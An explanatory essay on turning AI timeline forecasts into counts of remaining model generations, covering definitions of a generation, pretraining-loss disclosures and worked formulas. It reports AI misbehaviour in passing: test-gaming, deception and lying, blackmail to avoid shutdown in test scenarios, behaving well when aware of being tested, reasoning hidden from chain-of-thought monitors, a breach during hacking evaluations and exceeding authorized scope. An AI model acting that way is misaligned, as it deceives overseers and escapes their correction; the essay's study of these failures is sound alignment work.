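# Translating AI timeline forecasts into numbers of remaining model generations

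## Why count model generations as well as years?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or influence. Forecasters nearly always express it as a year, a range of years, or the probability that something happens before a given year. They can also measure the time remaining in model generations. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, and some months later trains a stronger one. Each such step is a generation, the time between two steps is the spacing, and the number of steps left before the forecast event is the count. The count matters most to people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers and users intend, because they learn much of what they know by studying each new model as it appears.

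### The making of a frontier model

The work starts with pretraining, in which a neural network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers after each prediction. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" because developers repeat one simple optimization step on a vast amount of computing power, and nobody fully understands the resulting system. The network at this stage, called the base model, contains a great deal of knowledge but has no settled way of behaving.

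Later training turns the base model into something people can use. The largest part of this training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Pachocki dates OpenAI's confidence in this method to mid-2023, when a project named RLSlow showed that pretrained models could learn to reason through a problem in a written "chain of thought". Developers also use reinforcement learning to shape the model's behavior. A grader, usually another AI, rewards behavior that matches a written specification. Pachocki thinks this works very well in the average case but can fail in situations the training did not cover.

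Testing begins before training ends, on saved snapshots of the model. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes automated auditing, Anthropic's main testing tool. An AI agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, calls this the best alignment measure so far, but a very imperfect one.

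Developers next use the model internally and then release it, sometimes months later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel said that Anthropic's employees had the Mythos model in February and the public got it around June. For those four months or so, people inside the company could study a generation that most outsiders could not.

### What researchers learn from a new model

Developers cannot fully predict what a training run will produce. Patel's example on the podcast was GPT-4.5, whose weaknesses became clear only after OpenAI had trained it and tried it out. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. There is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize what they learned in training to new situations, and Pachocki thinks one is unlikely to come soon without help from stronger AI. For now, he says, being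 able to check alignment methods on real models is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

The record of 2025 is the best evidence that this checking works. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, researchers could only argue about whether it would make models deceptive. Leike lists the problems that appeared in the first heavily trained models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tests in coding tasks, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, o3 lied a lot, and most models of that period would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being switched off. Anthropic's team responded with new training examples, new reinforcement-learning tasks and synthetic data for the grader. From Sonnet 4.5 onward, blackmail-type behavior fell to about zero in Anthropic's tests. On the automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) did much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus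 4 (May), and Opus 4.5 (November) did better again.

A model that recognizes a test might behave well only for the test, which would inflate these scores. Leike's team found signs of this and removed a dataset that was causing much of it in Opus 4.5. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned, and Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

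New models can also make an existing safety method less reliable. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the chain of thought to catch bad intentions. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable with the Astra class of models, the company's 2026 generation, partly because better pretraining lets a model do more without writing its reasoning down. Pachocki also considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could hardly have measured either change on the older model.

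The number of model generations left before AI becomes too powerful to correct limits how many times researchers can test and revise their methods. They can find out whether a method that fixes a fault in today's model still works at a higher level of ability only by trying it on a more able model. If it fails, they revise it and wait for the next one, so each generation allows one round. A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review on the Alignment Forum, argues more optimistically that people gain experience with each generation and add whatever is missing to the training data or the specification, without ever taking too large a leap. The commenter concedes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could break this argument, especially with no human in the loop.

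One objection is that researchers can run more than one experiment per generation. Leike notes that early snapshots of Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release, so at least one round of correction took place inside a single generation. Researchers also build "model organisms", models or test settings in which they deliberately produce misalignment to study it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, on their value as "a testing ground for iteration". Researchers in several fields can also measure progress without waiting for the next release. In weak-to-strong generalization, for instance, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, and researchers score how much of the stronger model's ability the training brings out. They can repeat this as often as their computing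 resources allow.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a proposal that rests on this reply. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He is asking for more time per generation. But he also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". So one generation can support years of work, but some of that work was impossible until stronger models existed.

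The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the count as the number of experiments left. The count still matters, though, because some faults appear only in more capable models, and no amount of repetition on a weaker one will reveal them. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives the central example. Researchers can find a fault, fix it and check the fix when a person can read a transcript and see whether the model misbehaved, but they lose that reliable check once the system is smarter than its overseer. Hubinger wrote that the field had "not really" met this problem yet, and Leike likewise describes current work as alignment "on easy mode". Reed, summarizing a 2026 interview with the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, writes that experiments on frontier models can approximate superintelligence only "from below". A clean test would be to spend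 years on one old model and then apply the resulting methods to a far stronger one. If those methods still worked, the count would matter much less.

The size of each step between generations matters as well as the number of steps. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every plan, theoretical or empirical, involves fitting solutions to a world that lacks critical feedback and hoping they generalize, and that the field must make these steps much smaller. Over a fixed distance in ability, more generations mean smaller steps, so each trial comes closer to the conditions of the next model. This assumes the dangerous system will descend from the models now under study. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, doubts that and works on the threat from an AI that uses a learning algorithm like the human brain's, different from large language models and more powerful.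 If Byrnes is right, ten more generations of language models might teach researchers little about the dangerous system.

### The event at the end of the count

A count of model generations needs an end point. The broadest one in common use is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the coming years, predicts that within a decade superhuman AI will have a larger impact than the industrial revolution. Transformative AI would be about as hard to date as the industrial revolution, which nobody could place in a particular month. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is often no more precise. It is usually defined as "human-level AI", which leaves open which humans and which abilities, and current models already outdo most people at some tasks while failing at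 others.

Careful forecasters therefore attach their dates to a milestone, meaning an exactly defined event. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists other events that people have in mind when they discuss timelines, including the first AI with some particular capability, the removal of humans from AI research, visible AI takeover, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The learning argument concerns the point of no return, because a fault discovered after it is too late to fix, but most published dates are for other events.

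A November 2026 debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil shows how much the choice of event matters. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These dates are thirteen years apart, but the two also answered a shared question, whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and Patel says they agree that this is not a huge difference. Some of the apparent gap comes from comparing a median with a probability, since a 20% chance before 2029 is consistent with a median of 2040. Still, anyone who converted "2027" and "2040" into model generations and compared them would be counting toward two different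 events, superintelligence and full automation.

### From months to models

The simplest conversion divides the time remaining by the time between generations. If a milestone is 24 months away (December 2028, counting from 6 December 2026) and a new generation arrives every 6 months, 24 ÷ 6 = 4 generations remain. Both inputs are illustrative.

If the time between model generations falls from 6 months to 3, the number of generations left before a date two years away doubles from four to eight. Researchers would get twice as many chances to test whether a method still works on a stronger model, but half as long to study each model. Readers need both the number of years and the number of generations to see both changes.

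The division relies on three assumptions, the first of which is a fixed date. Forecasters usually have a range of possible dates in mind and publish one of them. Many readers thought *AI 2027* predicted AGI in 2027, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Converting years into generations also assumes a fixed spacing between model generations. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. That would tend to shorten the spacing, while the slowdown he wants would lengthen it.

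Finally, it assumes that generations are distinct. The Anthropic models in Leike's comparison came out on three dates within about six months of 2025, and they could count as one generation or three, depending on the definition. Leike expects progress from current models to an AI that does alignment research at human level to look "pretty continuous", a series of incremental improvements with no obvious boundaries between generations.

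### Published statements about generations left

Alignment researchers often write about iterating from model to model but rarely say how many iterations they expect. The closest to a published count comes from an interview with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model games its grader instead of doing the task, will help for "the next few model generations". The summary doesn't give a number for "few" or show a calculation. The phrase also describes how long certain methods will keep working, not how many models are left, though the two may be close. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. At an illustrative spacing of 6 months, only two generations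 fit in a year (12 ÷ 6), so in that case "the next few" could be all the generations left.

Others give durations or leave the quantity vague. Amodei worries about what a misaligned swarm of AI agents could do in 6 to 12 months. Pachocki expects "further capability jumps" over the next few years, each at least as large as those since 2023, but doesn't say how many. Leike gives no count either, but thinks humans only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. The relevant count would then end at that model.

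In Transformer's article, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, argues that alignment has turned out easier than people feared, since developers can survive repeated failures and learn from them. He expects no single model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a great deal of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far followed a very smooth trend. The article also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies' plans, still fears there will not be enough time to iterate before AGI. Much of their disagreement is about how many tries remain, but the article gives no figure from either.

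## What counts as one generation?

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence". Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, scored it 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The release would count as a new generation if we counted whole version numbers but not if we counted gains on that index, so the two methods would also give different numbers of remaining generations.

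### Five definitions

The easiest way to count generations is by version number. A generation starts on the day a developer releases a model under a new number, and the person counting decides in advance whether to include decimals (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6) or only whole numbers (GPT-5, GPT-6). Anyone can apply this rule using public announcements. However, companies choose the numbers and attach them to products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as "a unified system" that decides when to answer quickly and when to think for longer, so the number covers several ways of running the product. GPT-6 Astra got its new number partly because it was more efficient. It scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's coding index while using a third of the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

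A frontier release is a model that outperforms every earlier release on some chosen measure. This definition suits outside researchers because it tracks the best model available to them. A common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 led that index for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has led for half as long. But the definition counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. Between September 2024 and April 2025, Epoch AI lists four record-setters: o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 to o1's 142.7, and their 90% confidence intervals overlap, so one of those four generations may reflect only measurement error. The definition also leaves out models that a developer uses only internally.

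Counting base models means starting a new generation whenever a developer pretrains a new network for its leading models. Large pretraining runs are too expensive for companies to start casually, but companies seldom announce which products share a base model. They can also continue training an old base model on fresh data, and there is no agreed point at which it becomes a new one. And not every new network marks a step forward in time. Anthropic put Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through later training in the same batch, and it would be odd to call four sizes of model four generations.

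Under a compute definition, a generation is complete when effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, has grown by a fixed factor, say ten. A developer that uses twice as much computing power, with methods five times as efficient, has completed one generation (2 × 5 = 10). Names and release dates don't affect the result, which makes this the best definition for comparing companies or extrapolating a trend. Outsiders have to estimate both inputs, however, and their estimates have been poor even for training compute, the simpler of the two. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's recent disclosures, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people often overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took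 less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less.

The remaining option is a fixed step in measured capability, such as 10 points on the ECI. Most forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so this definition is closest to what they predict. But it depends heavily on the index used, and two indices can give conflicting assessments of the same model, as GPT-6 Astra's scores show. The step size is also arbitrary, and 10 points near the bottom of the scale may not represent the same improvement as 10 points near the top. Finally, a capability score doesn't measure whether the model behaves well.

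### Loss and capability compared

These definitions can be tested on real models using two disclosures from late 2026. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use this measure to set shared safety standards. On December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's losses.

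Pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "chocolate". The pretraining loss is the average of this value over every token in the test text. OpenAI's figure of 0.904 for GPT-4o corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct next token (e^−0.904), and GPT-4.5's 0.876 to about 42%. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it does not affect this loss.

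Each company tests on its own code. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) points out, readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values, and a Claude loss of 0.279 does not beat a GPT loss of 0.904. Capability scores do cross company lines. Kaplan used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
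|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, yet their scores rise by 10.5 points. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rises by 22 points while the loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Equal losses don't prove that models share a base model, since separate training runs could end at the same loss, but even then better text prediction cannot explain the gains. One base model, or several equally good ones, can yield a series of capability steps.

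GPT-4.5, by contrast, predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a better base model does not necessarily make a more capable product. This is not quite a fair comparison, because o3 had heavy reinforcement learning for reasoning and GPT-4.5 did not. GPT-4o is a fairer one because it also lacked that training. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining does help when the later training is similar.

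METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suggests that loss and capability can diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands before it answers. METR offers this only as a hypothesis to explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend in 2026 while capability indices did not. It would also fit o3 and GPT-4.5.

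Anthropic's 2026 models include a smaller reversal. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower AECI score (175.8 against 177.4). That gap is too small to count as a generation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that an earlier AECI chart from METR had pairs of internal and public Claude models with the same dates and scores 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. dprkay took each pair to be two snapshots of one pretrained model, separated by about three weeks of progress at the trend of the time.

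### The same four years, counted four ways

OpenAI's disclosure is also the closest thing to an official record of its generations. It gives the base-model loss of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Eleven of the models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model from November 2026.

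OpenAI lists models, not pretraining runs, so readers have to infer which models have their own base model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each have one. GPT-4o almost certainly does too, because it uses a different tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), and a developer normally has to choose the tokenizer before pretraining starts. o1 and o3 appear to build on GPT-4o's base model or something very close to it. GPT-4.5 was a larger network, so it needed its own pretraining run.

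The next few entries are harder to classify. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. GPT-5.2 might therefore be an old base model with additional training. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but the chart alone is not enough to determine whether it shares a base model with GPT-5.3.

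*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw infers that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, that Spud fixed the problem, and that the run behind GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the losses. It implies at least one new base model in the spring of 2026 and another for GPT-6.2 Astra.

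The November internal model may count as one more generation. Its loss is 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap of 0.029 is about the same as the 0.028 gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which certainly had different base models. However, further training of GPT-6.2 Astra's base model could perhaps have produced the November model's lower loss.

That makes six well-supported base models among the eleven entries: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the spring 2026 model and GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-5.2 and the internal model also had their own base models, and GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 did not share one, there are nine. From first to last, six models span five steps and nine span eight. Each count in the following table is calculated in this way, as the number of steps after the starting model.

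| What is counted | From GPT-3.5 to November 2026 | From GPT-4o to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole version numbers (GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6) | 3 | 2 |
| Entries on OpenAI's list (the eleven named above) | 10 | 8 |
| New base models | 5 to 8 | 3 to 6 |
| Complete steps of 10 AECI points | not calculated | 4 |

Counting all 13 entries on the list gives 12 steps since GPT-3.5. The capability row instead counts a generation as a gain of ten points, roughly the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores rose 49.4 points from GPT-4o (127) to GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4), which gives four complete generations and nearly a fifth. A 20-point step would give 2 complete generations, and a 5-point step would give 9. There is no row for compute because OpenAI did not supply the numbers. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart plotted against training compute.

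The two and a half years since GPT-4o contain two to eight generations, depending on what counts as one. A forecaster who expects "four more" could therefore mean more than two and a half years or only half that long.

Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart, which informs the base-model row, may not correct for a change in tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer. The newer one tends to pack more text into each token, which would make each token harder to predict and could hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. These problems affect the size of the steps more than their number, because the evidence for separate base models comes partly from tokenizers, network size and OpenAI's remarks.

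### Which steps bring new failures

Alignment researchers can usefully count a model as a new generation if it could produce a failure they have not seen before. New base models are obvious candidates because they bring new abilities. A developer can forecast the loss of its next base model, but it cannot infer the model's abilities from that number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

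Better base models can also weaken oversight. 机器之心 cites OpenAI's Astra models, which can do more without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is better than earlier Claude models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan accepts this but replies that pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring.

Kaplan also has evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. In automated audits of the four Claude models that went through later training together, the average misalignment score (lower is better) fell as the base model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the audit. If the evidence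 holds up, each new base model still needs its own testing, but researchers should not assume that it will be less well aligned than the last.

The case for counting reinforcement learning is stronger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 and o3 had practically the same loss as GPT-4o. Yet test-gaming and deception by these three newer models occupied alignment teams in 2025. A researcher counting base models would have recorded no new generation while the field ran into several of its most important problems. Kaplan gives a plausible mechanism. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in the reward of just one can teach a model to chase scores, a tendency that heavy training then amplifies. 机器之心 adds that some recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

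Reinforcement learning has also supplied much of the recent capability growth. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. If so, two companies can reach the same kind of generation more than a year apart.

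Failures can also appear in a model that nobody has retrained. Developers run models inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, files and permissions, and a model that can only answer questions has few chances to break into anything. OpenAI's infrastructure was breached on July 19, 2026, during hacking evaluations called ExploitGym. dprkay links to OpenAI's report on the breach, which the company files under misalignment. OpenAI also used an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to build a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorized scope. Such incidents depend on what the model can access as well as how it was made. Wider deployment therefore gives researchers more to learn from the current generation, but it is a poor unit for a count. It grows continuously, and a new tool or a million new users does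 not produce a stronger model on which to try an old safety method.

The new test gives a reason not to rely on capability scores alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The two models tied on the Intelligence Index, so counting steps on that index would have missed a large change in behavior that alignment researchers study.

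The best unit for alignment work is therefore probably a substantial new round of training, either a new base model or a large increase in reinforcement learning on an old one. No developer publishes a count of these. OpenAI's record since GPT-4o contains at least five (o1, o3, GPT-4.5, the spring 2026 base model and GPT-6.2 Astra), and eight if every later entry among the eleven qualifies. Progress over the same period amounts to four full steps of 10 AECI points and most of a fifth. These steps are a reasonable substitute when the training history is secret, as long as someone separately counts new base models, which are the changes most likely to weaken the monitoring of a model's reasoning.

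## How does a forecast date become a count?

Once a forecaster has chosen a unit, such as a public release or a new base model, the conversion needs three numbers. M is the number of months until the forecast date, a is the number of months until the next generation arrives, and g is the spacing after that. If M is smaller than a, the date comes first and the count is 0. Otherwise:

count = 1 + floor((M − a) / g)

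The 1 stands for the next generation. "Floor" rounds down to a whole number, because a model still in training on the forecast date hasn't arrived.

In a hypothetical case, the milestone is 25 months away and generations arrive 6 months apart. If the next generation is one month away, models arrive in months 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, and the count is 1 + floor(24/6) = 5. If it is six months away, they arrive in months 6, 12, 18 and 24, and the count is 1 + floor(19/6) = 4. Dividing 25 by 6 and rounding down also gives 4, because this is equivalent to assuming that a generation arrived today.

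If the next generation is at most one spacing away, the starting point can change the count by at most one. A forecaster who doesn't know when the next model is due can treat every value of a from 0 to 6 months as equally likely, which makes the average count exactly M/g, or about 4.2 here. An error of one hardly matters in a count of 20, but if the milestone is five months away and the spacing is six months, the count is either 1 or 0, depending on whether the next model arrives before the milestone.

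Developers can change the starting point on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This adds about 1.5 months to a but has little effect on M. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. In the invented case, a rises from 1 to 2.5 months, the fifth model arrives six weeks after the forecast date instead of on it, and the count falls from 5 to 4. If a had started at 2 months, the count would have been 4 with or without the delay.

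### Which models to include

A model can "arrive" on several dates. The AI Futures Project dates the internal deployment of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to February 24, 2026 and its first release to April 7. On March 1, an Anthropic employee counting future generations would have left it out, while an outsider would have included it. Similarly, someone counting finished training runs starting on December 6, 2026 should leave out OpenAI's internal model from November, but someone counting public releases from that date should include it, assuming OpenAI releases it.

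A forecaster can count models by when the developer starts using them or by when they reach the public, as long as the choice is consistent, but the two methods can give different counts. Suppose in the invented case that each model reaches the public four months after the developer starts using it. The milestone is still 25 months away, and models are still six months apart. Insiders get their next model in month 1 and see five by the forecast date. The public gets its next model in month 5 and sees four (1 + floor(20/6)). The higher count applies to a developer's own safety team, and the lower one to academics who can study only released models.

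The count also depends on whether it includes the model that reaches the milestone. If five models arrive by month 25, the forecast date, and the fifth reaches the milestone, researchers can learn in advance only from the first four. This will happen often, because large gains in ability mostly come with new models. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to reflect this, so that a company that discovers a better method must train a model with it before getting the benefit. A better harness could still push an existing model past a milestone without new training. Usually, though, the number of generations before the milestone is one less than the number that arrive by the forecast date.

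### Spacing that shrinks or grows

So far g has been constant. Suppose instead that each spacing is q times the one before. The first generation takes g months, the next takes gq, the one after that gq², and so on. To add up n of these terms, call the total T, multiply it by q and subtract the result from T. Everything cancels except the first term and the one after the last, which leaves T − qT = g − gq^n. Therefore:

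months needed for n generations = g(1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

If q is exactly 1, the total is n × g. The count is the largest n whose total fits into the months available. The table gives the results for an invented case with 36 months left and a first spacing of 6 months.

| Change per generation | Count | Last arrival in time | Next arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter (q = 0.9) | 8 | month 34.2 | month 36.8 |
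| No change (q = 1) | 6 | month 36 | month 42 |
| 10% longer (q = 1.1) | 4 | month 27.8 | month 36.6 |

If each gap between models is just 10% shorter or longer than the last, the count rises or falls by a third. At q = 0.9, the gap before the eighth model is down to 2.9 months. Rounding also matters, because the ninth model at q = 0.9 misses the date by about three weeks, and the fifth at q = 1.1 misses it by slightly less. With 37 months instead of 36, the counts would be 9, 6 and 5 for q = 0.9, 1 and 1.1. No forecast of this kind is accurate to the month, so a difference of one generation is effectively noise.

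Forecasters disagree about whether a ratio like this is above or below 1. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks how much AI speeds up AI research and compares how long each doubling of that speedup takes with how long the previous one took. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the 2025 model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if nothing improved except AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. But the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. The same arithmetic applies to these ratios, but they can't simply replace q because a doubling of research speed is not a model generation.

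Small changes in such a ratio can move the date itself as well as the count. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model because one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With q = 0.9 and a first spacing of 6 months, the formula fits infinitely many generations into 60 months, so dates beyond that need a minimum spacing between generations.

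### Converting the whole forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2036. These dates are 24.8, 48.8 and 120.8 months after December 6, 2026. If we assume, for illustration, that the next model generation is 6 months away and that later ones follow every 6 months, the dates convert to 4, 8 and 20 generations.

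Each percentile can be converted separately because, at a fixed spacing, a later date never gives a smaller count. Converting the mean requires more information. The upper quartile is 12 generations above the median and the lower quartile only 4 below it, so late outcomes pull the mean up. For example, if the count is equally likely to be 2, 6, 14 or 30, with one value for each quarter of the forecast, the mean is 13, compared with the forecast's median of 8. If the last value is 60 instead of 30, the mean rises to 20.5 and the median stays the same. The mean therefore depends heavily on the latest quarter of the forecast, which is usually the part the forecaster knows least about. If the milestone might never arrive and new models keep coming, the mean is infinite.

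Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. In December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates. Counted from December 6, 2026 at the same invented spacing, the old forecast converts to 1, 11 and 116 generations. Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030, and Lifland added about a year and a half by judgment to allow for errors in the model and possible data shortages. At six-month spacing, that adjustment adds three generations.

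Old forecasts also need updating before they are used to count from a new starting date. Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast gave the milestone about a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If 2026 ends without it, the remaining 91% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance of arrival by a date that was originally 50% likely then falls to (50 − 9) ÷ 91, or about 45%. Question wording also affects survey forecasts. The AI Futures Project points out that answers to a 2023 survey of AI academics changed a great deal depending on whether the question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year matching a given probability.

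Someone planning alignment research may care most about the low end of the distribution, because a safety method that is ready a generation late may be useless, while one that is ready a generation early wastes some effort. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog made this argument for continuing to plan around *AI 2027*'s original dates after the group's forecasts moved later. In the invented forecast, a research program has about a 50% chance of running out of time if it needs eight generations of testing, and about a 25% chance if it needs four.

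If every team planned only for the low end of four generations, nobody would start a project that needs ten. Yet the same invented forecast gives about a 46% chance that at least ten generations arrive in time, if the probability is spread evenly between the stated dates. It makes more sense for some teams to work on methods they could use soon while others take on slower projects.

### When the spacing depends on the date

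The spacing between model generations probably depends on when the milestone comes, which using one spacing for every date ignores. If AI reaches the milestone in 2028, progress was probably fast, and new generations probably came quickly. Something probably slowed both progress and new generations if it takes until 2036. The table applies three invented patterns of spacing to the early and late dates from the invented forecast, with the next generation always one full spacing away.

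| Spacing | Count to end of 2028 | Count to end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months in both cases | 4 | 20 |
| 3 months if early, 12 if late | 8 | 10 |
| 12 months if early, 3 if late | 2 | 40 |

The late date is almost five times as far away as the early one. But if faster progress also means less time between model generations, as in the middle row, the count for the late date is only a quarter higher.

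Let D be the distance to the milestone on some scale of capability, v the speed of progress per month, and s the size of one generation on the same scale. The milestone is D/v months away, and generations are s/v months apart. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of generations remaining, D/s, which doesn't depend on v. A forecaster could therefore be very unsure how fast AI will improve and still be fairly sure of that number.

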